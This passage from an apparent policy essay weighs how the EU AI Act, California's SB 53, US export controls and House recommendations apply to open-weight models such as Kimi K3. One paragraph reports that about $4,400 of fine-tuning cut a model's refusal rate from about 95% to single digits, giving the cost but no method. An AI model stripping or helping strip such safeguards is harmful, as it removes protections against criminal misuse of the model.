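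R1 needed only a little more training than V3, so it would fall below both thresholds too. Yet Taboga describes it as roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science when it came out. Counting training operations is an easy way to identify models that were expensive to train, but it can miss capable models from efficient developers. To account for this, the EU lets the Commission designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

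Europe also partly exempts open-source models. A developer that publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, need not prepare the documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

To qualify, a model needs a suitable licence as well as published weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence fails if it bars commercial use, restricts products with more than a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Moonshot's K3 licence and Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open would probably fail because both require some large companies to sign separate agreements. The standard permissive licences would pass.

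California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and doesn't let the state block a release. It has no open-source exemption. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The law covers companies that themselves use, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so it doesn't seem to cover a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model.

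The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are, and the Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market. If a developer clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product sold there takes on the developer's duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. It would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no European office or customers, and ordering a model off the market would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

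### When an adapter takes on a developer's duties

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 32 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens, and a start-up fine-tunes all the weights on 1 billion more. The formula gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the original and 1.9 × 10²⁰ for the fine-tuning. The number of weights cancels out, which leaves

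1 billion / 18 trillion = 1/18,000

The start-up would have to train on 6 trillion tokens to reach the limit. If it doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model, the limit under the guidelines is a third of the relevant EU threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations, still more than 170 times what the start-up used.

Most adapters therefore stay below the EU limit, but Cursor's maker, Anysphere, may not. Based on its own figures, Anysphere appears to have used nearly six times as much computing to adapt Kimi into Composer 2.5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi originally. That would be about 17 times the EU limit and would give Anysphere a provider's duties in Europe, if a coding model counts as general-purpose.

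The test works well for identifying who has made a substantially new model, but it is bad at finding dangerous changes because some of them cost very little. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees' report estimates that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is less than a thousandth of the cost DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. A lower limit would cover more of these changes, but it would also cover thousands of harmless derivatives, and people who remove safeguards to commit crimes still wouldn't file the paperwork.

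### The American dispute over Kimi K3

The US had no comparable federal law when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, so officials looked at existing powers. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings that could discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List the year before. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent made the threat on 21 July.

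The Entity List mainly restricts what others may supply to a company. ChinaTechNews.com describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to the company's technology, but Zhipu is already listed, and customers of the American service Vercel were using its GLM 5.2 model heavily in July. Financial sanctions could go further by making it illegal to pay a developer, but DoorDash and Airbnb pay the Chinese developers nothing.

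The industry objected within days. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* recounts that a trade association of small start-ups was the first to oppose a ban. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Mistral and the start-up investor Y Combinator had signed it. Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, signed a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. RedMonk doesn't mention Anthropic signing.

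Most of the named signatories have a commercial interest in open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft hosts K3, and Hugging Face distributes the files. The letter is better evidence of how many businesses now depend on open-weight models than of whether the models are safe. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on how Chinese developers had trained their models. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the House committees' account, the agencies said six leading Chinese developers had distilled American frontier models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. This complaint is about how the developers got their training data, and it would be just as serious if they had kept their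 own models closed. The most direct remedies are better account checks and penalties for fraud.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the House report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically. According to Bot Mutiny, they would also keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

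A purchasing ban of this kind would be much easier to enforce than a general one, because the government can make contractors disclose which models they use. The ban would still need a rule for derivatives. Under Europe's one-third test, Composer 2.5 might count as Anysphere's own model, while a rule based on where its weights originated would ban it from federal work. The second rule is safer against hidden flaws in the base model, but it would also exclude some of the most competitive American products.

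The recommendations aren't binding, and private American companies could still use Chinese models after the report came out. The administration also has a framework for reviewing models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in October that the administration had not released the text, which left unclear which models it covers. Small developers can't easily comply with a framework they can't read. Bot Mutiny separately reports that in a lawsuit over the records, the government identified a seven-page voluntary framework dated 31 July and claimed it was exempt from disclosure.

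### Where a rule can take effect

| Point of control | What a rule can stop | What escapes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Publication of a model that fails a safety test | Foreign developers and dangers the testers miss | Developers, particularly small ones if every model needs a test |
| Model repository | Easy downloads of a known dangerous model | Foreign sites and files that people share directly | Repositories and honest uploaders |
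| Host | Misuse visible in customers' requests | Private copies and foreign hosts | Hosts, and customers who lose privacy |
| Chip or cloud supplier | Very large training runs and large-scale service | Small runs, chips already sold and other countries' chips | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their foreign customers |
| Application maker | Unsafe or undisclosed use in commercial products | Criminals and private use | Every company that sells a covered product |
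| User | Some crimes, through the threat of punishment | Anonymous or foreign offenders | Mainly offenders, if the rule is narrow |

Of the rules in the table, only a rule on developers can keep weights from becoming public. RedMonk observes that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more. Commercial motives probably explain much of the delay, but a regulator could still use that time to test the model.

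Such a rule may face a constitutional challenge in the US. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech. A court might treat weights differently because nobody can read trillions of them, whereas programmers read source code to learn from one another.

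The Chinese government can make Chinese developers delay releasing a model, which American law can't do. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness in AI and also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. Since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, that decision could affect what American hackers can download more than any law Congress passes.

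Repositories are convenient to regulate because only a few are important. Hugging Face, an American company, could remove a model within minutes, but users could turn to ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent in China. Removal would still deter casual users and slow the spread of derivatives, though it would do little against a criminal group that needs only one copy.

Rules for hosts are most useful with the largest models. A government could require hosts to verify customers, keep logs for a limited time and cut off attackers. The rule would cover most users of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but users of the much smaller GLM-5.3 could avoid it more easily by running the model privately. The extra work would be hardest on small hosts and would slightly raise the price of open-weight models.

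Application makers are often the easiest to reach. Authorities already supervise banks and hospitals, and can require them to test a product and disclose its base model without supervising that model's developer. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which apply whatever model the product runs on.

### What export controls can reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places where a government can stop something because there are few ways around them. Once weights are published, no such chokepoint exists, and American export regulations generally exclude software and technology that are already public. A licence requirement therefore has to take effect before publication or apply to something scarce, such as advanced chips.

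Restricting even a closed model can be ineffective if customers have alternatives. The Commerce Department lifted its June directive against two Claude models after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, sees this as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

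Rules can reach many developers by controlling advanced chips, which are scarce. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that extends controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that provide computing power remotely, as the law firm Wiley outlines in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Without the data-centre controls, a company that can't buy restricted chips could rent them abroad. The House Select Committee on China supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would require licences to export advanced AI chips to countries of concern.

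Export controls make large training runs harder but don't reliably prevent strong models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek built competitive models anyway by using it more efficiently. The controls do even less to restrict a model that is already public. Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) reports that when Moonshot published K3's weights, Alibaba had a system of its own chips ready to run the model, and a platform using Huawei's chips had also adapted it. An article in Just Security similarly concludes that export controls may delay but can't contain technology that spreads through open releases and fine-tuning.

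The extra time is valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. But the controls can also slow honest companies and encourage Chinese chipmakers to replace American suppliers, so the benefit of each delay may shrink.

### Should governments restrict, fund or leave alone?

People who would restrict releases above some level of dangerous capability point out that nobody can undo a mistaken release, while an unnecessary delay makes users wait only a few months. Another article in Just Security opposes blanket export bans but suggests that developers assess each model's risks. A model that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers, while lower-risk models would stay open. This would spare most newcomers from restrictions, and testing models' abilities directly would avoid the mistakes of a threshold based on computing power.

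One country's rules can't reach every developer. A US ban in November 2026 on releasing models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would have stopped nothing at first, because no American company had published a model that good and Moonshot's was already available. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also asks whether anyone could enforce a ban on using open-weight models. A large company would probably comply, but a private user with a downloaded copy would be hard to find.

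Regulating uses instead of models avoids this dependence on where the model came from. A hiring tool can discriminate whether its model is open or closed, and a rule about hiring covers both. Regulating uses also doesn't hold a developer responsible for everything strangers do with its weights. It is probably the better approach for ordinary commercial harms, since the company that causes them has customers, assets and an address. It is much weaker against hacking, because breaking into a bank is already illegal and the offender may be in a country that won't investigate.

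Others want the US to fund alternatives. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) would make safer American open-weight models a national priority, much as the House chairmen would. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour, which normally protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and capable, so a good American model could reduce dependence on them without forcing anyone to switch. RedMonk notes that China's support for its developers includes an $8 billion national AI fund.

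Private companies may not fill the gap reliably. In 2025 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." But Amazon released Ergo a year later, so subsidies may be less necessary than his remark suggests. The larger objection to subsidies is that an American model is no easier to recall than a Chinese one. Public money would reduce misuse only if it paid for methods that keep dangerous abilities out of a model, and those methods don't yet work well for hacking. A subsidised free model could also discourage American start-ups from training their own.

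The case for leaving open release unregulated is strongest where its benefits are immediate and the predicted harm is speculative. Start-ups can enter the market at low cost, customers can keep a model if its developer withdraws it, and researchers can test it without permission. Companies have also overestimated dangers. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, partly for fear of spam, and published it nine months later. Not regulating also avoids compulsory openness, which raises welfare in some economic models and lowers it in others.

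Unlike GPT-2, which couldn't break into a computer network, GLM-5.3 can build working attacks without human help. If governments wait for proof that a particular model has caused serious harm, its weights will already be on thousands of computers by then.
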